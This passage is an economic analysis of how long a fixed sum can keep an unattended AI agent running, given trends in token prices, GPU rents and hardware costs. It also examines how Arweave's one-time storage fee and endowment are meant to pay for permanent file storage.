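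OpenAI then cut the prices of models it had just released. Such cuts had been very rare, and Gundlach and colleagues had found only one case of a closed model changing price after launch. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna would cost 80% less and Terra 20% less, and credited more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that this came three weeks after launch and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI. In August, OpenAI cut Sol's price by more than 20%, as Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported. So the price of a named model can fall, at least while its maker is still using it to compete for new customers, but these cuts are weak evidence of what happens to the price once the maker has replaced the model.

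The price of a particular model can also rise. Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at an introductory price that was due to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). A funder who used the introductory price to calculate how long their money would last would have underestimated the yearly bill.

A user's bill can rise even if the token price stays the same, because the provider can change what it charges for. *Can't Keep Burning Tokens?* (Ye, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched from charging per request to charging per token in June.

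GPU rents give even less support for assuming a steady fall. In April, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared trying to rent a cluster of GPUs to trying to buy drugs (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). Li (2026) reported in *AI Token Expenditure Index Falls Nearly 20%* that demand for high-end GPUs and their fast memory exceeded supply, and that the shortage might last until 2028. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, still rented for $3.10 an hour on 21 November, according to Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. That is about $27,000 a year.

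GPU rental prices are also hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of actual H100 rentals in mid-October as $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate as $3.53. An estimate of the yearly bill based on advertised rates would have been 29% higher than one based on actual rentals.

The most striking fall in 2026 was in the average price that customers paid. Silicon Data, which tracks the computing market, calculates this average daily from the prices of more than 300 models, weighted by usage. Its index, which began in December 2025, nearly doubled before peaking in May, according to Li, though Ye says it more than doubled. The Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily puts the peak at $2.05 per million tokens and the level at the end of August at $0.97 (*Token Market Sees Volume Rise and Prices Fall*, 2026).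 By 21 November the index was $0.65, down from $0.79 a week earlier.

That is a 68% fall from the peak in six months. But if the index had roughly doubled to reach $2.05, it began near $1 and fell only about a third over its first year. Measuring from May therefore gives a much faster rate of decline than measuring from December.

Silicon Data explains that the index also falls when customers shift to cheaper models, even if no provider changes a price. Economic Information Daily describes companies doing this on a large scale from July, sending simple work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for hard tasks. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, token use grew 47% in August while spending grew 7%, so the average token cost about 27% less than in July. A program that kept using the same model saved nothing from other customers' switching.

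In November the average model price, weighted by use, fell 39% while GPU rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). A funder who rented a GPU to run an open-weight model, perhaps so that no company could withdraw it, would have paid more that month, while token buyers paid less on average.

### Why the savings go to buyers who switch

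The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell as new, cheaper models came out. The cheapest model that could match it was at first GPT-4 itself at $37.50, then GPT-4 Turbo at $15, Mistral Large at $6, Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 and finally Phi 4 at $0.12. These six models came from five companies. A customer could have got most of the saving while staying with OpenAI, whose GPT-4o mini cost $0.26 in July 2024, but would still have had to change the model's name in the program and check that everything worked.

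Makers of closed models have little reason to cut the price of an old one. They would rather move customers to a newer model that costs less to run, and the customers who remain are those who don't compare prices or are no longer there to do so. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. After the July price cut, Terra cost 60% less than GPT-5.5 had at its launch three months earlier. A program still set to use GPT-5.5 would save nothing unless OpenAI also cut that model's price.

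Even a buyer who switches may save less than the list prices suggest. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of the older Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and its input and output prices are 60% lower. But an agent re-reads its earlier text at every step, mostly from a cache, a stored copy that the provider bills at a lower rate. Anthropic notes that these cache reads make up most of the cost of running agents, and they are only 20% cheaper on Opus 5.5 than on Fable 5.1. If they made up 60% of an agent's Fable 5.1 bill, switching would save 36%.

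Old open-weight models have a better chance of getting cheaper under the same name, because several companies can host them and compete. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2-7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024. But the competition may not last. Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models had become more expensive, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. They removed these increases from their data, which made sense for a study of technical progress, but the increases are some of the most relevant prices they found for a program that nobody has updated in six years.

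A program could switch models by itself, reading a marketplace's price list every month and choosing the cheapest model above a certain benchmark score. An AI agent might even test the candidates on its own past work. But a benchmark score is a poor guarantee of usefulness. Epoch AI points out that developers may train models on benchmark questions, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the models more useful. A cheaper model with the same score might misread the instructions that the funder wrote for the old one, and after the funder's death nobody would be checking. A balance prepaid to one provider will also usually buy only what that provider sells, so to switch providers the program would need money it could spend elsewhere.

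### Low, middle and high rates

The right rate of price decline to use in a runway estimate depends more on whether the program can change models than on which study is most accurate. Three rates cover the plausible range.

| Case | Yearly decline | $1,000 yearly bill after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the program never switches | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Middle: it switches occasionally | 35% | $116 | $13 |
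| High: it always uses the cheapest adequate model | 80% for 5 years, then 35% | $0.32 | $0.04 |

The low rate is the sensible default for software that nobody updates. Prices for closed models have rarely changed after launch, the 2026 cuts applied to models that were still new, and GPU rents rose in November. Costs can also go up when introductory prices end or cheap hosts drop old models, so a cautious funder should test a 10% yearly rise as well.

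For a program that somebody moves to a new model every year or two, 35% is a reasonable estimate. It is close to Du's 36% for mid-tier models, the 41% that Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest group of models, and the fall of about a third in Silicon Data's index since its launch. These figures measure different things, so their agreement is partly luck. But the weakest group is a good guide to the long run, because within a few years an agent that needs only today's ability will be using what then counts as a weak model.

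The high rate, 80% a year, is the bottom of the five- to tenfold range in Gundlach and colleagues' study and close to the 78% they found for the cheapest open-weight models. It suits a program that switches automatically without breaking. Epoch AI's faster rates rest on fewer prices and on a period that ended in early 2025. The limit is set at five years because token price records go back only about six years. It hardly affects the sum needed, because at 80% a year the first two yearly bills make up 96% of everything the program will ever spend on inference.

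A 90% annual price decline is well supported for some abilities over a year or two, but it gives absurd results over longer periods. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, cost $0.10 per million tokens in 2024. After ten years of 90% declines, a million tokens would cost a hundred-billionth of a dollar. That would have to cover the chip, the building and the staff as well as electricity. Even if all of it went on electricity, at the 12.78 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier for disk drives, it would buy only enough to lift a grain of rice about a metre.

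Some causes of the fall in prices can also happen only once. The investment firm a16z, which popularised the subject in November 2024, listed smaller profit margins and quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) among the causes, and expected that the decline might slow. A host cannot keep cutting its margin after it reaches zero, and numbers already stored in four bits cannot be shortened much further. Even the fall in disk prices slowed after three decades, and inference prices have a far shorter record.

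A funder's risk is mostly in the first few years. Someone who expects prices to fall 90% a year would set aside only 1.11 times the first year's bill and expect it to last forever. If the program then stays on one model and its price stays the same, the money runs out after about 13 months.

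## How many years of inference a given sum buys

How long a given sum can keep an AI agent running depends on how often the agent wakes up, how much text it reads and writes each time, and what the provider charges for that text. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, wakes them every 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* puts one wake-up at about 100,000 tokens if the agent re-reads its whole history, and at 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts afresh. Prices for the main commercial models range from $0.10 to $8 per million input tokens. Together, the choice of model and whether the agent re-reads its history can change the cost of reading by a factor of more than a thousand.

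### Three reference agents

Three imaginary agents, all using a mid-priced model, illustrate the scale. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the same rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, $2.50 per million tokens stored in a short-lived cache, and $0.10 per million tokens read back from it.

The daily agent checks a few web pages once a day and starts each run with no history. Phala's *Understanding OpenClaw's Token Usage* reports about 8,000 tokens of standing instructions in every request, and Anthropic estimates an average web page at 2,500 tokens, so 20,000 input tokens is a reasonable allowance. The agent caches these tokens, re-reads them in each of four more steps and writes 2,000 tokens, which costs about 8 cents a day.

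The hourly agent does the same, but loads its whole history of 100,000 tokens. Each wake-up costs 31 cents. The cache has expired by the next hour, so the agent pays to store the history again.

The all-day agent runs continuously and writes 50 tokens a second, or 4.3 million a day. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured how much an agent reads, using 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five software repairs. Output was 2.7% of the tokens, so the agent read about 36 tokens for each one it wrote, and 96.3% of the tokens it read came from the cache. At the same proportions, the all-day agent's inference costs $73 a day.

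Qu and colleagues list tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and retries alongside inference, but put no prices on them. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- **Tools:** Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. The first two agents make one search per wake-up and the third makes 500 a day.
- **Cloud:** A small server costs $5 to $20 a month according to ClawDocs' *Cost Management*, an unofficial OpenClaw guide, and the first two agents pay $10. The all-day agent uses Anthropic's hosting at $0.08 an hour.
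- **Transaction fees:** Each agent pays five cents a day. An agent that never pays in cryptocurrency would pay nothing.
- **Retries:** One wake-up in five fails, and the agent repeats it until it works. That takes 1.25 attempts on average, which adds 25% to inference and tools. The all-day agent has no spare hours, so failures reduce what it gets done and leave its bill unchanged.

| Cost per day | Daily agent | Hourly agent | All-day agent |
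|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $0.08 | $7.44 | $72.59 |
| Tools | $0.01 | $0.24 | $5.00 |
| Cloud | $0.33 | $0.33 | $1.92 |
| Transaction fees | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Retries | $0.02 | $1.92 | none extra |
| Total | $0.49 | $9.98 | $79.56 |
| Yearly bill, from rounded daily cost | $183 | $3,650 | $29,200 |

The retry allowance may be too low. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software repairs, with four attempts per model at each repair. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably tell when a task is hopeless, so they keep exploring and re-reading. An unattended agent that uses the same web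 page every day would face a hopeless task daily once that page disappeared.

### Comparison with reported bills

Published bills for agents are scarce and rough. *I Was Born With $30 and a 25-Day Countdown* (solido, 2026), a post written by an AI agent, puts an hourly wake-up at $0.05, or $1.20 a day, an eighth of the hourly agent's bill. The figure is doubtful. According to a comment under the post, the agent used a free model on a local computer, and the post's own tally shows the budget falling by 40 cents after two wake-ups rather than the 10 cents its estimate implies. Models are also poor at estimating their own usage. When Bai and colleagues asked them to predict their token use before a task, every model guessed too low.

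The same post mentions a second agent, sami, which had $478 left of $600 on its eighth day, so it was spending about $15 a day. The title of one of sami's articles, "I Die Every 30 Minutes", suggests that it wakes twice an hour. The hourly agent would cost about $20 a day if it woke that often. The two figures are encouragingly close, though the comparison relies on one second-hand figure.

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes a heavy OpenClaw user who ran several sub-agents in parallel and spent over $400 on Claude in a week, or about $57 a day. It also mentions people losing $20 overnight to a badly configured wake-up schedule.

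MiniMax gives a far lower figure for its own model M2.5, $0.30 an hour at 50 tokens a second. That is $7.20 a day, a tenth of the cost of the all-day agent's inference. Most of the gap comes from M2.5's lower price, $1.20 per million output tokens. But writing uses up $5.18 of the $7.20, and at the full input price the rest buys only about three tokens of reading for each token written, compared with 36 for Kimi K3. Caching would allow more reading for the same money, but MiniMax's figure still looks more like the cost of a model that mostly writes than of an agent that mostly reads.

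### From a sum to a number of years

Suppose a funder leaves $10,000 for the hourly agent, the money earns no return and prices change once a year. The first year costs $3,650. If prices rise by 20% a year, the second costs $4,380, which leaves $1,970. The third year would cost $5,256, so the money runs out after about 2.4 years. If prices stay flat, the money lasts 2.7 years.

If prices fall by 20% a year, the first three years cost $3,650, $2,920 and $2,336. The remaining $1,094 pays for a little over half of the fourth, so the $10,000 lasts 3.6 years. The critical endowment, which is the total cost of all future years, is $7,300 if prices halve every year and $4,056 if they fall by 90% a year. In both cases, the $10,000 would in theory last indefinitely.

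| Agent and sum | Up 20% a year | Flat | Down 20% | Down 50% | Down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, $1,000 | 4.1 years | 5.5 years | no end | no end | no end |
| Daily, $10,000 | 13.6 years | 55 years | no end | no end | no end |
| Daily, $100,000 | 25.8 years | 548 years | no end | no end | no end |
| Daily, $1 million | 38.4 years | 5,479 years | no end | no end | no end |
| Hourly, $1,000 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
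| Hourly, $10,000 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | no end | no end |
| Hourly, $100,000 | 10.2 years | 27 years | no end | no end | no end |
| Hourly, $1 million | 22.1 years | 274 years | no end | no end | no end |
| All-day, $1,000 | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| All-day, $10,000 | 125 days | 125 days | 125 days | 125 days | 125 days |
| All-day, $100,000 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | 5.2 years | no end | no end |
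| All-day, $1 million | 11.3 years | 34 years | no end | no end | no end |

A sum that covers less than a year of inference gains nothing if prices fall later. If prices rise 20% a year, even ten times as much money buys at most about 12.6 more years.

The flat column suits an agent that stays on one model. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) recorded the same prices more than a year earlier. The rising column is also plausible, since OpenAI's August price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion that ends on 30 November, according to its price list.

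If someone occasionally moves an agent to a cheaper model, the price of its inference might fall by 35% a year. At that rate, $10,000 would run the hourly agent for about seven and a half years, and $10,429 would run it indefinitely.

### Why "no end" means less than it seems

"No end" means only that the money never runs out at the assumed prices. In the case where prices halve, the hourly agent's eleventh year costs $3.56, which would have to cover a server, 8,760 web searches and all the inference. Model prices may fall very fast, but there is no reason to expect server and search prices to fall as fast.

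If the server, searches and transaction fees stay at today's prices, they cost $248 a year, including searches wasted on retries. The cost of inference still halves every year and totals about $6,800. That leaves $3,200 of the $10,000 for the other expenses, enough for about 13 years.

The daily agent is affected much more because server and transaction fees make up over three-quarters of its bill. If those two costs never fall, $1,000 lasts about six years when everything else gets 20% cheaper a year. It lasts about seven when everything else gets 90% cheaper a year, and even free inference would hardly extend that.

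The agent may also stop while it still has money, because its provider withdraws the model or closes the account, or because prepaid credit expires. In 2026 one of Willison's scheduled jobs failed because GitHub had retired GitHub Models, a service that gave programs access to models from several companies. Willison had missed the announcement and learned of the retirement from the error message, but a funder who had died would have seen neither.

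### Which input matters most

For the hourly agent, how long the money lasts depends far more on the choice of model and the amount of history the agent re-reads than on investment returns. In the table, only one factor changes at a time, and prices stay flat.

| Change to the hourly agent | Cost per day | How long $10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 | 2.7 years |
| Uses Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 | $35 | 9 months |
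| Uses GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 | $1.20 | 23 years |
| Starts afresh, with 5,000 tokens | $1.71 | 16 years |
| Stores its history in a 12-hour cache | $4.00 | 6.8 years |
| Wakes every 30 minutes | $20 | 1.4 years |
| Never has to retry | $8.06 | 3.4 years |
| Needs two attempts per success | $16 | 1.7 years |
| Money earns 3% a year | $10 | 2.8 years |

On OpenAI's price list, storing text in the 12-hour cache costs twice as much as storing it in the 30-minute cache. But with the 12-hour cache, an agent that wakes every hour stores its history twice a day instead of 24 times. This cuts its bill by 60% without changing the model or the work.

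Small details of a price list can also make a sum run out sooner. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same basic price as GPT-6 Luna, but Anthropic charges five times as much for any request with more than 100,000 tokens of input. If the hourly agent used Haiku and its history grew past that limit, its bill would rise from $1.20 to $3.30 a day.

Bai and colleagues found that input drives the cost of agents, whereas Smékal found that output made up 51% of it. Both can be right, because the split depends on the price of cached text and on how long the agent sleeps. Output is about 60% of the all-day agent's inference bill, because its cache stays warm. It is only 6% of the hourly agent's bill, nearly all of which is for re-reading. Shorter answers would therefore lower the all-day agent's bill but barely change the hourly agent's.

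Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Willison reproduces figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for the total cost of running its benchmark. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same prices, $2 and $10 per million tokens, but the benchmark cost $2,407 on Argon and $7,260 on Sonnet. GPT-6 Astra's tokens were five times as expensive as Sonnet's, but the benchmark cost less on Astra, at $5,324.

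A trial run is the most reliable way to estimate what an agent will cost. Smékal tried to predict the cost of a new coding task from four others and was typically wrong by 161%. A single test run costing 11 cents reduced the error to 36%. The estimate still had to be multiplied by 1.9 after one test run, and by 1.7 after ten, to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. A funder who measured $10 a day in one trial and multiplied it by 1.9 would plan for $19 a day, and the $10,000 would last 1.4 years. Random differences between runs average out over thousands of wake-ups, but if the trial was unrepresentative, the estimate will be wrong every year.

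### Keeping up with the best models

An agent that always uses the best model may get no benefit from falling prices. In July 2026 OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 for input and $30 for output. By November it was GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. With three input tokens for each output token, that is a 42% rise in four months. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol over the same months, at $2 and $10, paid 64% less.

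The best models sometimes get cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price 20% below Fable 5.1's, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. But the price of matching a recent best model can fall much faster. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token, and Artificial Analysis scored it 55, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

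An hourly agent that always uses the best model costs $35 a day, so $100,000 lasts 7.7 years if the price of the best model stays flat. If the agent needs only the ability of today's mid-priced models, and prices fall by 35% a year, about $10,000 could in theory run it indefinitely.

A newer model can also split the same text into a different number of tokens. Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 produce about 30% more tokens from a given text than its earlier models did. Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5, but an agent that switched to it would save only about 13% on the same text.

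### When token use grows

An agent that never clears its history uses more tokens each time it wakes up. Phala found that a five-turn conversation cost 13 times as much as a single-turn one, because each new request includes all the earlier messages. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model reads five times as much on the fifth turn as on the first, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 times as much over all five turns.

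Suppose the hourly agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each wake-up. The history grows from 100,000 tokens to one million, the most Sonnet 5.5 can take in at once, in just over five weeks. By then the agent costs $88 a day. The $10,000 that would have lasted 2.7 years runs out in a little over four months, long before any yearly fall in prices could help. Starting afresh or summarising old text prevents this, but somebody has to set that up in advance and accept that the agent will forget some things.

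If token use doubles every year while prices halve, the yearly bill stays the same and the money runs out after 2.7 years instead of lasting indefinitely. If prices fall by 90% a year and use still doubles, $4,563 would cover the bills indefinitely.

### Renting inference or buying a machine

A funder can also buy a computer and run an open-weight model on it, which appears to be good value in published comparisons. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested small open-weight models on consumer graphics cards. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and the hardware added $0.01 to $0.05 when its cost was spread over two years. They calculated that at 30 million tokens a day, the hardware would pay for itself in under four months. Pan and colleagues estimated three months or less for models of around 30 billion parameters on a single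 $2,000 Nvidia RTX 5090 card.

Both estimates depend on keeping the machine busy. Knoop and Holtmann sent it many requests at once, as a small company might, while a single agent mostly sends one at a time. Pan and colleagues assumed that the buyer would use the card's full output during working hours. They also valued that output at the prices of much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and left out maintenance and staff costs.

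Buying hardware makes the most sense for the all-day agent. Pan and colleagues put the RTX 5090's speed at 150 to 200 tokens a second, well above the 50 the agent needs. If the rest of the computer costs another $2,000 and the whole machine lasts four years, the hardware costs $1,000 a year. The card draws 575 watts, so its electricity costs about $756 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, bringing the total to about $1,756. Renting GPT-6 Luna for the same work costs about $1,600 a year. If the hardware lasts only two years, as Knoop and Holtmann assumed, owning it costs over 70% more than renting.

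Renting is much cheaper for the hourly agent. Its inference on GPT-6 Luna costs about $150 a year, while an owned machine would lose $1,000 a year in value and stand idle most of the time.

Large models are even less suited to running on purchased hardware. Pan and colleagues estimated that Kimi K2 needs 16 data-centre cards costing $240,000. Over four years, the cards and their electricity cost about $68,000 a year, while renting inference on a mid-priced model for the all-day agent costs $26,500 a year. Even if the cards were fully used during working hours, running Kimi K2 on them would take nearly six years to become cheaper than using GPT-5, and the cards may not last that long.

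Ownership still has the advantage that no company can withdraw the model or raise its price after the funder is gone. A funder with $10,000 could buy the $4,000 machine and have enough left for nearly eight years of electricity. But that leaves nothing for a replacement, and setting aside $4,000 for one would leave less than three years of electricity. The owner also gets no benefit from falling inference prices until someone installs a better model or buys a better machine. If the power supply fails in the third year, about $4,000 will still be in the account, but somebody has to notice, order the part and fit it.

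## Paying once for permanent storage

A computer that keeps running after its owner is gone will eventually need someone to replace a part. Arweave, a storage network launched in June 2018, handles this by paying strangers to keep copies of files on disks they buy themselves. The uploader pays once, and most of the fee goes into an endowment that covers every file on the network (Williams, Kedia and colleagues, *Arweave*, 2023). The network's software pays this money out over time to people who prove that they hold the data.

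Arweave calls these people miners. They can join or leave at any time, and none signs a contract with the uploader. The network has its own blockchain and its own coin, AR. Uploaders pay in AR, miners earn it, and the endowment holds only AR. A file's survival therefore depends on both storage costs and the price of AR.

### How miners prove that they hold copies

When someone uploads a file, their software cuts it into pieces of up to 256 kibibytes (about 262,000 bytes). It calculates a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if any part of the piece changes. It then combines the hashes and hashes the results, repeating this until one hash is left, which the blockchain records. Anyone can later use that final hash to check that a piece belongs at a given position in the file, without having the rest of the file.

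All the files on the network form one long sequence, divided into partitions of 3.6 terabytes. There were 103 partitions in November 2025, or about 371 terabytes, according to Arweave's *Getting Started*. Before storing a partition, a miner encrypts it with a key based partly on the miner's own address, a step called packing. Each address therefore needs its own encrypted version, which stops a miner from presenting one copy as two. A miner could cheat by keeping one unencrypted copy and encrypting pieces only on request, but Williams and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 19 times as much as storing the packed pieces.

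About once a second, a calculation that nobody can speed up produces a new random number. This number selects 400 consecutive pieces in each partition that the miner holds, and another 400 that may be anywhere in the dataset. The miner hashes the selected pieces, and if a result is above a certain threshold, the miner adds the next block to the blockchain and collects the reward. The network adjusts the threshold so that somebody wins every two minutes on average. A miner with only a few partitions usually lacks the second set of pieces, so it gets about half as many chances per partition as a miner with the full dataset.

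Each block has to include only one or two pieces as proof, but over thousands of blocks, the amount of data miners hold can be estimated from how often they win. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a miner claims to have 20 copies and wins every 120 seconds on average. With only 19 copies, the average would be about 126 seconds, and the chance of keeping up the 120-second average for two weeks would be about one in four million.

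This is good evidence of how much data the network stores in total, but only weak evidence that it stores any particular file. A miner with the full dataset who deleted ten gigabytes of dialect recordings would lose less than 0.01% of the chances to win. Arweave's *Protocol* describes optional blacklists that miners can use to refuse unwanted data, and miners also have to obey their local laws. The network offers enough money for 20 copies but lets each miner decline to store a file, so it does not support the 2025 claim in Permaweb Journal, published by an Arweave-based project, that it "guarantees at least 20 full replicas of every file".

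Arweave's *Motivation* also makes the uploader responsible for sending a new file to several miners, or to an intermediary, until enough miners have copied it. Paying the fee doesn't by itself get the file copied, so funders should check, while they still can, that the copies exist.

### What the uploader pays and who receives it

The network has to set a price in AR without data on what a disk costs in dollars. It divides the coins miners have recently earned by the storage they provide to get a price for storing one gibibyte for one minute. Williams and colleagues describe using a six-week average. If somebody finds a cheaper way to store data and adds more disks, the same reward is spread over more storage and the price falls.

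The upload fee is about 200 times the first-year cost of storing 20 copies, plus 5% of that amount for the miner who adds the upload to the blockchain. Secondary accounts differ on how the network divides this fee. Permaweb Journal puts the miner's immediate share at about 5%, while ArDrive's *Arweave Economics and the AR token* treats the payment for the first 200 years and the payment into the endowment as separate parts of the fee.

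The miner's share is not stated in the protocol papers, but it is in the network's source code. Under the pricing settings in *ar_pricing.hrl*, the miner gets 1/21 of the fee (4.8%) immediately and the endowment gets the rest. An older rule in the same file gave the miner one-sixth. Permaweb Journal is therefore right about the split, and ArDrive's two payments are really one, since the endowment's share pays for the 200 years of storage.

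Miners also earn newly created coins and a share of upload fees. For every block, the software calculates what storing 20 copies of the whole dataset should cost and subtracts this other income. The endowment pays any remaining cost.

Combining the formulas in Williams and colleagues' paper gives a simple rule for when that happens. Suppose miners earn R coins per block from the other two sources and hold N copies of the dataset. The price of storing one copy for the length of a block is R/N, so 20 copies should cost 20R/N. The endowment therefore pays

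20R/N − R

The endowment pays nothing when miners hold 20 or more copies. If they hold only ten, it adds R coins, which doubles their income. The larger reward raises the next price estimate, so pay keeps rising until miners return or the endowment is empty. In practice the change is gradual, because the software uses averages and limits how fast the price can move.

If the endowment runs out, the network creates new coins to pay miners and doubles the price of future uploads, under rules in *ar_pricing.erl*, another file in the source code. This is an exception to the supply limit of 66 million AR, which Blockworks' *Token Transparency Arweave* (2026) describes as a hard limit. The network can always pay miners the required number of coins, although those coins may be worth very little.

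### Why 200 years of storage can last forever

AR in the endowment earns no interest, so the critical endowment is the yearly bill divided by the rate at which costs fall. If costs fall 0.5% a year, that is 1/0.005, or 200 yearly bills.

Imagine a fund of coins that can buy 200 years of storage at today's price. It pays for the first year and has enough left for 199. The price then falls by 0.5%, so the remaining coins buy 199/0.995 years, which is 200 again. If this happens every year, the fund can always buy another 200 years of storage. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the price of the coin stays the same.

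The source code uses 199.5 years instead of 200 because it treats the payments as continuous, dividing the yearly cost by −ln(0.995), or 0.0050125. With the miner's extra 5%, the uploader pays for about 209.5 years in total.

If costs fall faster, much of the money is never used. At a 2% yearly fall, the critical endowment is 50 yearly bills, so three-quarters of the fund would never be needed. ArDrive's example, in which a 2% fall stretches the 200 years to 300, greatly understates this effect. At the 38.5% that Williams and colleagues give as the historical average, 2.6 yearly bills would be enough.

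### One terabyte on Arweave and at Amazon

In July 2025, Permaweb Journal put the price of storing a terabyte on Arweave at about $16,000. Amazon charged about $23 a month, or $276 a year, to store the same amount on S3, so Arweave's one-time fee would have paid for about 58 years at Amazon. If Amazon raised its price by 46%, the fee would cover about 40 years.

A funder could also invest the $16,000 and use it to pay Amazon. If Amazon's price never changed, a return of just under 1.8% a year would cover the storage indefinitely. At a 3% return, $9,476 would be enough. Arweave is expensive by this measure, but it doesn't need a living person or an institution to manage investments and keep an account open, as paying Amazon does.

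The miner who adds the upload receives $762 of the $16,000, and the endowment receives the other $15,238. Spread over 20 copies and 200 years, the endowment's share is $3.81 a year per copy, or about 32 cents a month. Permaweb Journal estimates that miners earn 25 cents to $1 per terabyte a month and calls this 20 to 100 times cheaper than Amazon S3. However, that range fits the cost of a single copy, while Amazon's price already includes redundancy. Twenty copies of a terabyte would cost $5 to $20 a month, which is much closer to Amazon's $23.

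Permaweb Journal also uses miners' earnings to calculate a second breakeven point of about seven years. That figure matters little to a funder, who must pay the full $16,000 whatever the miners earn.

The dollar price of an upload can change quickly because the network sets the fee in AR. If AR loses half its value overnight, an upload immediately costs half as many dollars. If miners later leave because their rewards are worth less, the fee in AR rises. A quote from even a few months ago is therefore a poor basis for a budget.

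### Whether storage will keep getting cheaper

A yearly decline of 0.5% is a very cautious assumption given the history of disk drives. At Williams and colleagues' average of 38.5% a year, the cost of storing a gigabyte would have fallen by a factor of about 36 billion in 50 years. *Arweave*, an earlier paper on the protocol by Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues, gives a lower average of 30.57%. They calculated the cost of storing a gigabyte for an hour by dividing a drive's price by its capacity and the average time before it fails.

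Storage costs have fallen more slowly since 2010 than long-run averages suggest, but the 16% yearly fall that Rosenthal estimated for 2013 to 2017 is still 32 times the rate Arweave's endowment needs.

The price record for cloud storage is less reassuring. Rosenthal and colleagues found a 3% yearly decline up to 2012. Amazon then cut its price faster, from about 13 cents per gigabyte a month to 2.3 cents, which averages about 12% a year through July 2025. But Amazon last cut its standard rate in December 2016, and the price then stayed the same for more than eight years.

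Arweave's price should follow the cost of disks more closely than Amazon's does, because anyone with cheap disks can start mining, whereas Amazon's customers find it hard to leave. This holds only while enough miners compete, since a few large ones could hold back storage to keep the price up.

Prices can also rise, as they did for both disk drives and cloud storage in 2025 and 2026. If the cost of storage rises by 46% just after an upload and stays there, coins that would have paid for 200 years of storage will pay for only 200/1.46, or 137 years. For the coins to last indefinitely, costs would have to fall by 0.73% a year from the new level, instead of 0.5%.

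| Yearly change in storage costs | Paid for 200 years | After a one-off 46% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | 49 years | 42 years |
| Up 2% | 81 years | 67 years |
| Flat | 200 years | 137 years |
| Down 0.25% | 277 years | 167 years |
| Down 0.5% | no end | 230 years |
| Down 1% | no end | no end |

A single jump in costs does much less damage than a small rise that continues every year. Money that would cover 200 yearly bills at today's prices lasts 137 years if costs go up by 46% and stay there, but only 81 if they go up by 2% every year. A temporary jump hardly matters, since three years at prices 46% above normal would use up only 1.4 extra yearly bills.

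The rise in storage costs may also be smaller than the rise in drive prices, since miners pay for electricity and maintenance too. If drives make up half their costs, a 46% increase in drive prices raises the total by 23%, and the payment covers 163 years of storage instead of 200.

A large endowment can also last a long time even if some costs never fall. If half of the yearly bill stayed the same forever and the other half fell by 16% a year, an endowment of 200 times the first year's bill would last about 394 years. Princeton's one-time charge left much less room for error.

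### An endowment held in its own coin

The endowment is much more vulnerable to a fall in the price of AR. The coin peaked at $90.94 on 5 November 2021, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. In August 2026, The Block's *Arweave (AR) USD Price* gave a market value of $119.4 million for 65.7 million coins, or about $1.82 each, which is 98% below the peak.

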